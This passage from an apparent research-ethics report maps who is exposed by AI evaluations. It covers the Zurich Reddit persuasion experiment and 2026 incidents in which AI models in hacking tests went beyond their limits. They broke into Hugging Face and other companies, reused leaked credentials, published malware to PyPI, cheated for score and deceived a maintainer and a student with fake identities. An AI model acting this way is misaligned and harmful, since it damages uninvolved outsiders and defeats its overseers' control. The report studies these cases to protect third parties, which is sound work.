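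Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that publication could draw attention to how much AI lowers the barriers to dangerous biology. They published anyway because they thought hiding the finding would make it harder to develop safeguards. They reported aggregated results and left out operational details, which reduces what a reader could copy. However, the central finding, that novices benefit from these models, is itself useful to an attacker.

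### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Persuasion experiments test whether a model can change what people believe or do. Most researchers recruit participants. But between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich experimented on users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, without telling them. Users of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view.

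The researchers remain anonymous but described their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They used AI models to write replies and posted them through accounts that looked like those of ordinary users. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 1,783 comments.

The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions:

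- In the generic condition, the models saw only the post.
- In the personalised condition, another model first read up to 100 of the author's previous posts and comments. It inferred the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, and the models used these details to write the reply.
- In the community condition, a model trained on successful replies imitated the forum's usual style.

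Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17%, replies in the community condition 9%, and human replies about 3%. Profiling people therefore made little measurable difference, although the researchers could not have known this beforehand.

A researcher checked every comment for harmful or unethical content before it was posted. Several comments still relied on invented identities. *META*, by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. Another comment accused members of a religious group of causing hundreds of deaths.

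The researchers' instructions to the model that did the profiling also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

#### The ethics committee's advice

An ethics committee at the university had reviewed the work beforehand. Ho (2025) reported in the *Washington Post* that the committee's review covered a wider project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. One of the project's four studies would use chatbots in online forums.

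A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had said to the researchers that the study would be exceptionally challenging. In advice that was not legally binding, the committee advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

The researchers told neither the users nor the moderators in advance, and the forum prohibits undisclosed AI-generated comments. The researchers had planned to use arguments based on people's values, but switched to personalised arguments from models they had adapted to the forum. The CMV Mod Team also reported that the researchers made this change without returning to the committee.

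#### How the moderators, the university and Reddit responded

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025. They admitted breaking the forum's rules and apologised, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to oppose publication, review how it had approved the study, apologise publicly, and require researchers to get moderators' permission before experimenting on a forum's users.

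The ethics committee replied that it had investigated and the lead researcher had received a formal warning. It promised stricter scrutiny and coordination with online communities. But it had no legal power to prevent publication. The university considered the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress.

The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment in late April. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, then called it "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. Reddit banned all the accounts involved. The university said it would investigate further, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

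#### Who the experiment exposed

The 1,061 posts are a better guide to the number of people exposed than the study's final sample of 478, which excludes posts that were later deleted. The people who wrote the other 583 posts had still received AI-written replies, and a model had profiled some of them. Some people may have written more than one post, so the number of people exposed may be below 1,061.

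Other people could read and answer the comments too. A survivor of abuse might have responded to an invented account of abuse, believing it was real. The false identities could also mislead readers about what survivors or Black men think, which affects members of those groups who never visited the forum.

The forum depends on people trusting that they are arguing with other people. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, questioned whether the forum could still serve its purpose without that trust. Moderators had to handle the complaint and answer users' questions. Other researchers may also suffer, because the moderators regularly help with studies when a team approaches them first.

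Some of the harm may fall on people with no connection to the forum. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reported that Reddit was doing more to verify that users are human. Such checks can burden users who prefer to remain anonymous.

The Zurich researchers had a serious scientific reason for avoiding a laboratory, since people who know they are in a paid experiment may react differently from people in ordinary life. Users of this forum had also asked for opposing arguments, but they had not agreed to hear them from fictional people or to let a model infer their ethnicity. The Zurich team also created the deceptive messages itself, whereas the Storm researchers altered spam that criminals were already sending.

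The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. This avoids exposing users to new messages, although it still uses their writing. It only partly replaces a test on live users, because researchers cannot tell from an old discussion whether a new argument would have changed the mind of the person who started it.

An exposure map might have drawn the researchers' attention to the forum's readers and to the groups that the false identities represented. It probably would not have prevented the experiment, because the researchers went ahead even after the ethics committee raised the two most obvious problems.

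### Persuasion experiments with consent

Researchers can deceive participants more safely if the participants know they are in a study and learn the truth afterwards. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, involving 3,996 adults in the United States, that tested whether AI models could make people believe conspiracy theories. When participants gave consent, the researchers warned them that they might encounter inaccurate information.

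Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model the researchers had instructed to argue for or against the theory. In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by an average of 12.1 points when it argued against it.

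Afterwards, the researchers told the misled participants about the deception. In a second conversation, a model corrected the false claims from the first, and these participants' average belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started.

Costello and colleagues also protected people outside the study. In the fourth experiment, they tested whether participants would spread the theories on social media by asking them to write mock posts and say how likely they would be to share them. They used mock posts because they considered it unethical to induce anyone to publish false claims. This made the measurement less direct, but it avoided exposing participants' friends and followers to falsehoods.

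This design still exposes participants to some risk. The researchers measured the effect of the correction immediately, so their result doesn't show whether the reversal lasts. The misleading conversations also increased participants' trust in AI and their belief in other conspiracy theories, but the reported reversal concerns only the theory under discussion. Anyone who left before the second conversation would have missed the correction.

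In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) limited the harm further by inventing what the model had to promote. The Google DeepMind team recruited 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India for nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro. An internal ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work.

In the finance and health studies, the model argued for one of two fictional investment funds or food supplements. The policy studies used real political questions but fictional charities. Participants could give up part of their bonus payment to donate to a charity, invest in a fund or try a supplement, which let the researchers measure behaviour that seemed to have real consequences. Because the funds and supplements were fictional, nobody could go on to buy a harmful product. At the end, participants had to watch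 a video, read an explanation and pass a quiz about what had really happened.

The researchers considered it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they measured small changes as a sign of what a model might do when more was at stake. They accepted that this limited what they could learn. The result may not carry over to decisions about someone's life savings or medical treatment. Costello and colleagues came closer to real manipulation by using real conspiracy theories, but their participants bore more risk.

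The choice of participants also affects who bears the burden of research. Akbulut and colleagues recruited through crowd-work platforms, where people do small online jobs for pay, and some of these workers may find it hard to turn down an offer. But there was a scientific reason to include people from several countries, because the effects in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States. Testing only in those two countries could have left Indian users less well protected.

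### Red-teamers and reviewers

Some of the people an evaluation exposes work for the evaluator. Red-teamers try to make a model produce harmful output, and reviewers read what it produces to score it or stop it from reaching anyone else. They can appear in any row of the table, including rows for evaluations that have no human participants. The seven-part list in *The Menlo Report* would class many of them as researchers, which makes it easy to overlook crowd-workers who have little control over the study.

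How much people have to read depends partly on how the evaluator scores the results. Akbulut and colleagues wanted to count the manipulative techniques in their model's replies, such as appeals to fear or guilt. They had crowd-workers, experts and members of their own team label 499 replies from 271 conversations, with the crowd-workers alone supplying thousands of labels. The researchers used these labels to check an AI judge, which then assessed all the replies from the policy studies, so people had to read only a small part of the material.

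Automated scoring helps red-teamers less, who have to think of harmful requests and see whether they work. It also would not remove the need for checks like the Zurich team's, in which a person read each comment before it became public. Some of those comments described sexual abuse in the first person, and reading many such comments could be distressing, particularly for someone with similar experiences.

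It is uncertain how often such work causes lasting distress, and the number of replies a person reads is a poor measure of it. The subject, the length of the work and the freedom to stop also matter. An evaluator could tell reviewers beforehand what they are likely to see, let them refuse particular topics without losing pay, and ask about their well-being during the work and some months later.

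## Outsiders reached by OpenAI's and Anthropic's cyber tests in 2026

Unlike red-teamers and reviewers, the companies and account holders whose systems AI models entered during hacking tests in 2026 did not know that a test was under way. In OpenAI's case containment failed, and in Anthropic's case a misconfiguration left the test environment open to the internet.

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers whose models did the damage. Hugging Face published its own account of the break-in it suffered, so readers can compare it with OpenAI's. For most of the other outsiders, the developer's description is the main evidence.

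### OpenAI's test and the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and published a technical report in August. Two of its models, running with reduced safeguards, were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released the same month. The other, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, was responsible for most of what followed.

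The models inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the tasks, and they broke in to look for them. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, databases and internal messaging system.

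The stolen credentials included dozens of keys to services run by other companies. Each key was a possible way to reach another outsider, whether or not a model used it. One model also altered a private code repository and drafted a change to Hugging Face's software. The change was never released, but it could have affected the site's users if it had been.

The models accessed five customer datasets, according to the part of Hugging Face's technical timeline reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The names and files of all five suggest a connection to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a related benchmark. The only customer records the models read were technical data about searches.

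OpenAI adds that its models copied some private data into public datasets on Hugging Face. One model encrypted a private CyberGym archive and uploaded it in five parts. In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, where other people might have read them. The owners of such data were therefore exposed to other people as well as to OpenAI's models.

The models seem to have destroyed little. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, said that whenever the models sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they used a setting that only simulates the result (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered failed.

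Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes rebuilding the compromised machines, replacing credentials, bringing in outside forensic specialists and reporting the break-in to law enforcement. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, but advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Users whose data the models never touched therefore had some extra work, and law enforcement received a crime report that resulted from a test.

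Other developers' safeguards also hindered the response. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, which refused much of the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Forlini identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. A smaller victim might not have had the equipment to do the same.

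#### Account holders and a Modal customer

The models broke into Hugging Face from OpenAI's systems by going through other people's accounts and computers. Some of those people had nothing to do with either company's work on AI testing.

On 10 July, a model found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other models. Each credential allowed changes to the user's account. The models used exposed credentials like these to begin the break-in. Besides losing control of their accounts, the users could have come under suspicion, because some of the attack would have appeared under their names.

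OpenAI research other than the hacking test also exposed Hugging Face's users. In May, during an unrelated research workload, OpenAI's models used six other exposed Hugging Face credentials, created a repository and requested access to two restricted benchmark datasets. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in.

Another outsider was a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, that ran a CyberGym application anyone on the internet could reach without a password. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited an unnamed source for the connection to CyberGym and described CyberGym as the project behind ExploitGym. OpenAI confirmed in August that the application was CyberGym's. A model took control of the customer's part of the system, found nothing there that helped with its task, and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face.

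Modal told Axios that its platform "was not compromised in any way", and Hugging Face corrected its own account to say the same. But Modal had to answer questions about an attack that passed through its computers. An exposure map therefore needs separate entries for a cloud company and its customer, since the customer can lose control of a system while the cloud company faces damage to its reputation.

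In a July update, OpenAI reported that its models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services. The models used one account to relay traffic and stage the attack, and another to store data. They only read from the other two and did not use them to compromise Hugging Face.

The August report gives more detail about an account on a service it calls "Organization 1", which the models used from 9 to 13 July to store credentials and attack code. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the service beyond the use of that account. The account is probably the storage account from the July list, and the relay may be the Modal customer's application. However, OpenAI does not say which entries on the two lists correspond, so adding the lists together could count some outsiders twice.

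OpenAI also mentions a few accounts that models accessed during other evaluations. The models also used public websites for sharing text, capturing web requests and taking screenshots, without breaking into them. The operators of these sites unknowingly provided services for an attack.

At least one other exposure led to no reported harm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reproduces messages in which one model proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. It flagged the idea as an ethical concern and asked the other models to agree or object, and one rejected it. The owner still belongs on an exposure map because the models had identified a real person they might deceive.

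#### JFrog and the users of its software

The models also found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing and distributing software packages. OpenAI ran Artifactory in its research environment, but JFrog had no part in the test. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog and helped it check the repairs. Willison (2026) noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws.

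Other organisations that run Artifactory were already at risk from these flaws before the test, and would have remained so if nobody had found them. The test added a different risk, because the models' logs contained working attacks on software these organisations were still using. Once JFrog published a fix, they had to install it before criminals could work out what it repaired. With respect to these flaws, the test may have left the organisations better off, provided that OpenAI protected the logs and the organisations installed the fix promptly.

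### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six (about one in 23,500) in which a model had broken into real systems. These systems belonged to three organisations.

This rate is weak evidence of how dangerous any particular test is, because four of the six runs used the same flawed scenario. Counting runs can also understate how many outsiders were reached, since a single run placed harmful code on 15 computers.

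All six runs involved test environments from Irregular, a company that builds and helps run evaluations. In its instructions, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither knew that the models could reach the internet.

#### A company that shared a fictional target's name

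Irregular had invented a company for the models to attack, but the name matched a real company's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company and found the real one online. It extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.

Anthropic considers this the most serious of the three incidents. It does not describe the database's contents, but if they included information about customers or employees, those people were outsiders too.

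In all four runs, the model's written reasoning eventually identified the company as real. In two, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Identifying the target as real did not lead the model to stop the attack in any of the four runs.

#### A security firm and 14 other systems

In the second incident, a document inside a simulation had instructions for employees of a fictional company to install a software package that did not exist. Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with a real email provider so that it could use PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It then created a malicious package with the same name and published it there.

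The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. During that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a scanner at a security firm that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the firm's credentials to a collection point that the model had set up, and the model used them to enter more of the firm's systems.

The model had not targeted the firm and had no information about it when it published the package. The firm was exposed because its work involves running code that strangers publish. The owners of the other 14 systems were exposed in the same way, although Anthropic reports no further break-ins there.

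Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern. It did not recognise the authorities that certified its internet connections, and it took the systems' 2026 date as a sign that the environment was staged.

#### A company found by scanning

In the third incident, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target and searched the internet for alternatives. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. Later it noticed that the application was in a cloud account with no connection to the challenge, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

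Anthropic's figure of three organisations covers only those whose systems a model entered without authorisation. It leaves out PyPI, the owners of the 14 other systems that ran the package, and the owners of the other targets in the scan. A scan usually does much less harm than a break-in, and many internet-facing systems are scanned constantly. But thousands of owners were one step away from a more serious attack, and the model stopped only after breaking into a real company.

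### A similar incident with an OpenAI model

Irregular's test environment also let an OpenAI model reach the internet. In August, OpenAI disclosed that a fictional target's name had matched a real domain, and that its model had exploited the real website. The model found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still in progress.

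OpenAI does not name the site, and Anthropic does not name the company in its first incident. They may be the same, so the two disclosures may include fewer than four victims. If they are the same, models from both developers attacked the same company because of a single badly chosen name.

OpenAI's statement also confirms that one of its models acted outside the permitted network in the UK AI Security Institute's test. By contrast, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported finding no evidence of models hacking third parties in an initial scan of its own evaluations. An initial scan may miss cases, particularly when the victims have not noticed the break-in. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had detected the break-ins.

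### Matching the outsiders to stakeholder lists

The table shows the outsiders reached in OpenAI's ExploitGym test and Anthropic's three incidents. The last column is original analysis comparing each outsider with the lists in *The Menlo Report* and the guide by Davis and colleagues.

| Outsider | Relation to the test | Exposure | Category on a standard list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hosted data related to the benchmark | Break-in to production systems; stolen credentials and code | Yes: platform providers |
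| Owners of five datasets | Their data appeared related to the benchmark | Models accessed the data and copied some of it | Partly: end users |
| Other Hugging Face users | None | Work of replacing access tokens | Yes: end users |
| Holders of exposed Hugging Face credentials | None | Models used their accounts | Partly: end users |
| Modal's customer | Ran a related benchmark | Loss of control of its application; use as a base for the attack | Partly: system operators |
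| Modal | Hosted the customer's application | Damage to reputation | Yes: platform providers |
| Holder of the "Organization 1" account | None reported | Models stored credentials and attack code there | Partly: end users |
| JFrog | Made software that OpenAI used in its test environment | Newly found flaws; repair work | Yes: software maintainers |
| Other organisations using JFrog's software | None | Possible leak of attacks; need to update | Yes: end users |
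| Company with a fictional target's name | None, apart from the name | Stolen credentials; access to a database | Only broadly: private institutions |
| Security firm | None | Stolen credentials; access to further systems | Only broadly: private institutions |
| Owners of 14 other systems | None | Their systems ran malicious code | Only broadly: non-subjects |
| PyPI | Public service that a model used | Hosted malware for about an hour | Yes: platform providers |
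| Company found by scanning | None | Break-in to a web application | Only broadly: private institutions |
| Owners of the other scanned targets | None | Scanning; possible break-in | Only broadly: non-subjects |

The lists cover everyone in the table, partly because categories such as "private institutions" and "non-subjects" are so broad. An evaluator could include both categories in an exposure map and still have no reason to think of the security firm or the company that was affected because of its name.

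The narrower categories are more useful because evaluators can use them to identify specific organisations with some connection to the test. Listing the makers of the software in its test environment would have led OpenAI to JFrog. Checking which websites host material related to a benchmark would have led to Hugging Face and perhaps to the CyberGym application.

The three organisations in Anthropic's count had no connection to what the tests were measuring. One shared a name with an invented company, another installed a public package as part of its normal work, and the third had a weakness that a model happened to find. Several of the outsiders in OpenAI's test also had no connection to what it was measuring, including the holders of the exposed credentials, who were involved only because those credentials worked.

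The narrower categories mostly centre on the system under study, but some of the people most directly affected in these incidents owned things that a model used to reach somebody else. These owners most closely match Bailey and colleagues' class of "secondary stakeholders", or intermediaries, but the worksheet has no separate column for that class.

The evaluators also exposed themselves to legal risk. Schneier asked why the authorities had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and compared the incident to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped onto the internet. A charge could be hard to prove if prosecutors had to show that OpenAI intended the break-in.

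### Two explanations

Anthropic and OpenAI explain their incidents differently, and each explanation suggests different entries for an exposure map.

#### Operational failure

Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an "operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, which is how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. The models had instructions to attack a target and false information about where they were. They reached the internet through an open connection and used basic attacks. Anthropic says checking every connection beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

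If this explanation is right, an exposure map should start with the test's set-up. For each barrier, the evaluator asks whom the model could reach if the barrier were missing. The evaluator can also check whether invented company and package names match real ones, which would have revealed the danger in the first two incidents. Contractors' environments need particular attention because an error in one can expose outsiders to several developers' models, as happened with Irregular.

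The explanation accounts better for how the incidents began than for how they continued. Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it had identified the target as real in its reasoning. Anthropic says the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed about its environment, and plans more training to address this. Only the newest model stopped when it identified its target as real. Anthropic cautions against reading much into this difference because the three models faced different situations.

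#### Model behaviour

OpenAI puts more weight on what its models did. It identifies four patterns of misaligned behaviour: cheating for a better score, persisting with apparently impossible tasks, communicating through unauthorised channels, and adopting goals from one another. It also blames missing safeguards. OpenAI's current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

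The models' reasoning supports this explanation. One model wrote that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized" and might be outside the scope of its task. Another paused over the same concern, then continued when a different model sent it the message "GO". Some models refused to take part, but an evaluator could not have known beforehand which runs would end in refusal.

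Under this explanation, the design of the tasks also affects who is exposed. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another during the incident. The models were also more likely to join these discussions when they had longer to work. A very hard task with a generous time limit may therefore expose more outsiders than an easier one, even with the same network and safeguards.

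The map would also need to include people who have something the model could use. A model trying to raise its score may look for the answers, then for a password, and then for a computer to use it from, and each step can involve a different outsider. Axios reported that the UK AI Security Institute had seen every model it tested try to cheat on its hacking evaluations at least some of the time, so cheating is not limited to the two models in OpenAI's test.

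#### How far the explanations conflict

The two explanations overlap more than the companies' descriptions suggest. OpenAI attributed its model's internet access in Irregular's test to a misconfiguration. In its August account of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also acknowledged an operational problem, saying that staff had seen unauthorised communication and internet access in late May but incident responders had not understood their significance.

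A test's set-up can also change how a model behaves. After the break-in, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and supporting software it uses in ChatGPT. The models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100. This result comes from OpenAI's own test, and it does not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software. It still suggests that evaluators could protect outsiders without making the model less capable.

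Clear instructions about scope are the easiest change to make, but they do not always keep models within it. Anthropic thinks its models probably would not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had explained which systems they could attack. The UK institute's instructions did explain this, and models still went beyond the permitted networks. An evaluator therefore needs to include outsiders on the map even when the instructions place them out of bounds.

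## Mapping exposure when the tested model chooses its own targets

Security researchers usually choose the systems their study will touch. The Storm researchers chose the botnet, the network that hosted their proxies and the websites they imitated. They could not name the people who would receive the spam, but they knew how it would reach them. The worksheet that Bailey and colleagues applied to that study depends on such knowledge, because researchers fill it in by identifying who owns, runs or uses the systems they have chosen.

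In a hacking test, an AI agent chooses many of its own targets. The evaluator gives it a goal, some tools and a network connection, and it may try to reach the goal through a company or person the evaluator has never heard of. These outsiders won't appear on a list of the systems the evaluator means to involve.

The map therefore has to start from the model's reach, meaning everything the model could affect with its access and tools, whatever the evaluator intended. For each kind of access, the evaluator works out what the model could do with it and who would bear the consequences. The Australian government's November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends a similar first step, which is to model how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also cautions organisations against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. A map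 of reach also describes the people such misuse would affect.

Starting from reach also keeps attention on the evaluator's decisions, such as whether an agent can send email at all, even though the evaluator may not know whom it will email. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, made the related point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that describing these agents as "going rogue" can obscure the human choices that made the incidents possible.

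### The UK institute's test in July 2026

The hacking test that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began on 25 July 2026 is a good case for trying out such a map. The institute deliberately gave the models open internet access, so they could reach outsiders from the start without any failure of containment.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute wanted to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The institute ran seven models on the two ranges, with 122 runs in total. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and used virtual machines to keep the agents away from its other systems.

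In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) traces to nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into myNetwork, an open-source project unrelated to the test and hosted on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent picked the project because the developer's email address used a domain that also appeared in the test environment's DNS cache, a record of recently looked-up internet names. The agent wrongly concluded that infecting the project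 would give it control of a system in the cyber range. It submitted its code and used invented identities to press the developer in charge of the project to accept it, but the developer refused.

UK AISI's set-up contributed to this. In some runs, agents working on the harder range received the instructions for the easier one, which made the task appear unsolvable without going out of scope. But the institute does not consider this a full explanation, because some agents with the right instructions behaved the same way. It had listed the networks that agents could attack, but had not specifically told them not to use the open internet against others or deceive people. It had thought such instructions unnecessary for models with safety training.

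### What a map could have included beforehand

The map below is original analysis, made after the outcome of the test was known. To limit hindsight, it gives each row a reason that was available by 25 July.

By then the institute knew that the agents could run code and use the internet, that the classifiers were off, and that nobody had built monitoring specifically for the test. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in four days earlier. Irregular had described experiments in which agents with ordinary tasks turned to hacking when security measures blocked them. The institute could not have used Anthropic's three incidents, because Anthropic identified them only on 24 July and published its account on 30 July.

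| Path | Outsiders | Exposure during the run | Exposure after the run | Reason to include it by 25 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing or changing code | Maintainers of public projects; users of their software | Maintainers receive malicious changes; users install any that maintainers accept | Harmful code stays online | Researchers had already sent flawed code to the maintainers of the Linux kernel as an experiment |
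| Sending messages | Anyone with a public address or account | Deception; malicious files | Recipients continue to believe false claims | GPT-4 had deceived a TaskRabbit worker in an earlier test |
| Opening accounts | GitHub; email and file-transfer services | Breaches of their terms; extra work for their staff | Abandoned accounts and files | An agent needs accounts to publish code or send messages |
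| Breaking into systems | Owners of systems on the internet; their customers | Theft, damage or interruption | Stolen data in the evaluator's logs | OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face |
| Planting instructions for AI tools | Developers whose AI tools read public web pages | The tools run harmful commands | The instructions stay online | Prompt injection, as this technique is called, was already well known |

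Only one of the five paths requires the agent to break into anything. GitHub lets strangers open accounts and suggest changes to other people's code, and email lets them write to almost anyone. An evaluator who checked only whether the agent could get past a security barrier would have missed the other four paths.

UK AISI says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A map of what a model could reach would have looked much the same for the earlier models, since they had the same access, but how likely a model was to use that access, and how skilfully, had changed. An evaluator therefore needs to review the map for each new model, even if the test environment stays the same.

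### Comparing the map with what happened

The next table compares the map with the outsiders whom the agents reached or tried to reach. The last column is again original analysis.

| Outsider | What happened | Did the map cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer of myNetwork | Received malicious code, deceptive emails and pressure from invented users; an agent also hid instructions for the maintainer's AI coding tool | Yes, as a type of person |
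| A second developer | Received deceptive emails | Yes, as a type of person |
| Users of myNetwork | Would have received the malicious code if the maintainer had accepted it | Yes |
| GitHub | Hosted false accounts and malicious projects; suspended an account and received an appeal from the agent | Yes |
| Email and file-transfer services | Carried the agent's messages and files | Yes |
| Operators of Tor and other proxy services | Carried traffic whose origin the agent wanted to disguise | No |
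| The student who warned the maintainer | Argued with the agent's false identities and tested its code | No |

The institute informed GitHub and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had interacted with. The institute's investigation found no real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

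The map covers the maintainer only as one of the very many people who maintain public software. Finding this maintainer beforehand would have been difficult. The institute could have searched GitHub for names that appeared in the test environment, much as an evaluator can check whether an invented company shares its name with a real one. This would have helped if the domain in the DNS cache was unusual, but the search would have returned too many people to be useful if the domain belonged to a common email provider.

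#### The student

The largest gap in the map concerns Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas who noticed the malicious code and warned the maintainer. The agent altered the code to hide what it had done, argued with Demir, and used a second account to pose as a user who had independently reviewed the change. SC Media, citing an interview with Reuters, reports that Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt his own conclusion. He confirmed his conclusion by running the code in an isolated environment. According to a diagram from the institute's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent briefly had access to the environment of a suspicious user who tested the code.

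Demir was exposed because he tried to protect someone else, not because he owned, ran or maintained anything the agent was trying to get. The security firm in Anthropic's second incident was similarly exposed because it installed the malicious package to check it. An evaluator could identify such people by also asking, for each path, who is likely to notice the activity and step in. They include volunteer reviewers and security researchers for public code, and moderators for forum messages. These people can suffer more than inconvenience, because an agent trying to continue has a reason to discredit them.

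#### Links between runs

The map also treats each run as separate. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents and explaining how to reuse its accounts. The Decoder reports that later agents found and used these accounts. An outsider reached in one run could therefore become easier to reach in the next. Cleaning up between runs would reduce this risk, but the evaluator first has to notice that the agent has left something behind.

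A map of what the model can contact also leaves out incoming connections. Some agents opened hidden pathways that made malicious tools inside the test environment available from the public internet, where strangers could have found and used them. The map shows this exposure only if the evaluator considers who could contact the test environment.

### How many outsiders to expect

The map shows whom a test could affect, but not how many people it is likely to affect. A simple calculation gives a first estimate:

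**expected outsiders exposed = runs × chance per run of reaching outsiders × outsiders reached per such run**

In the institute's test, agents went beyond the scope in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If, for illustration, each of those 10 runs had reached three outsiders, the total would have been 30. This total counts an outsider once for every run that reached it, so GitHub could be counted several times.

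An evaluator planning a test has to estimate how likely it is to expose outsiders and how many it could expose, and both can vary within the same test environment.

#### The chance depends on the model

The 8.2% figure is an average across very different models. Mythos 5 went beyond the scope in 21% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%, and the other five models in none. If the institute had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs, it could have expected about 26 such runs at the same rate, instead of 10.

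The institute later measured this difference in simulations that could not affect real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, placed eight models in 100 hacking scenarios. Each scenario had a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

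| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

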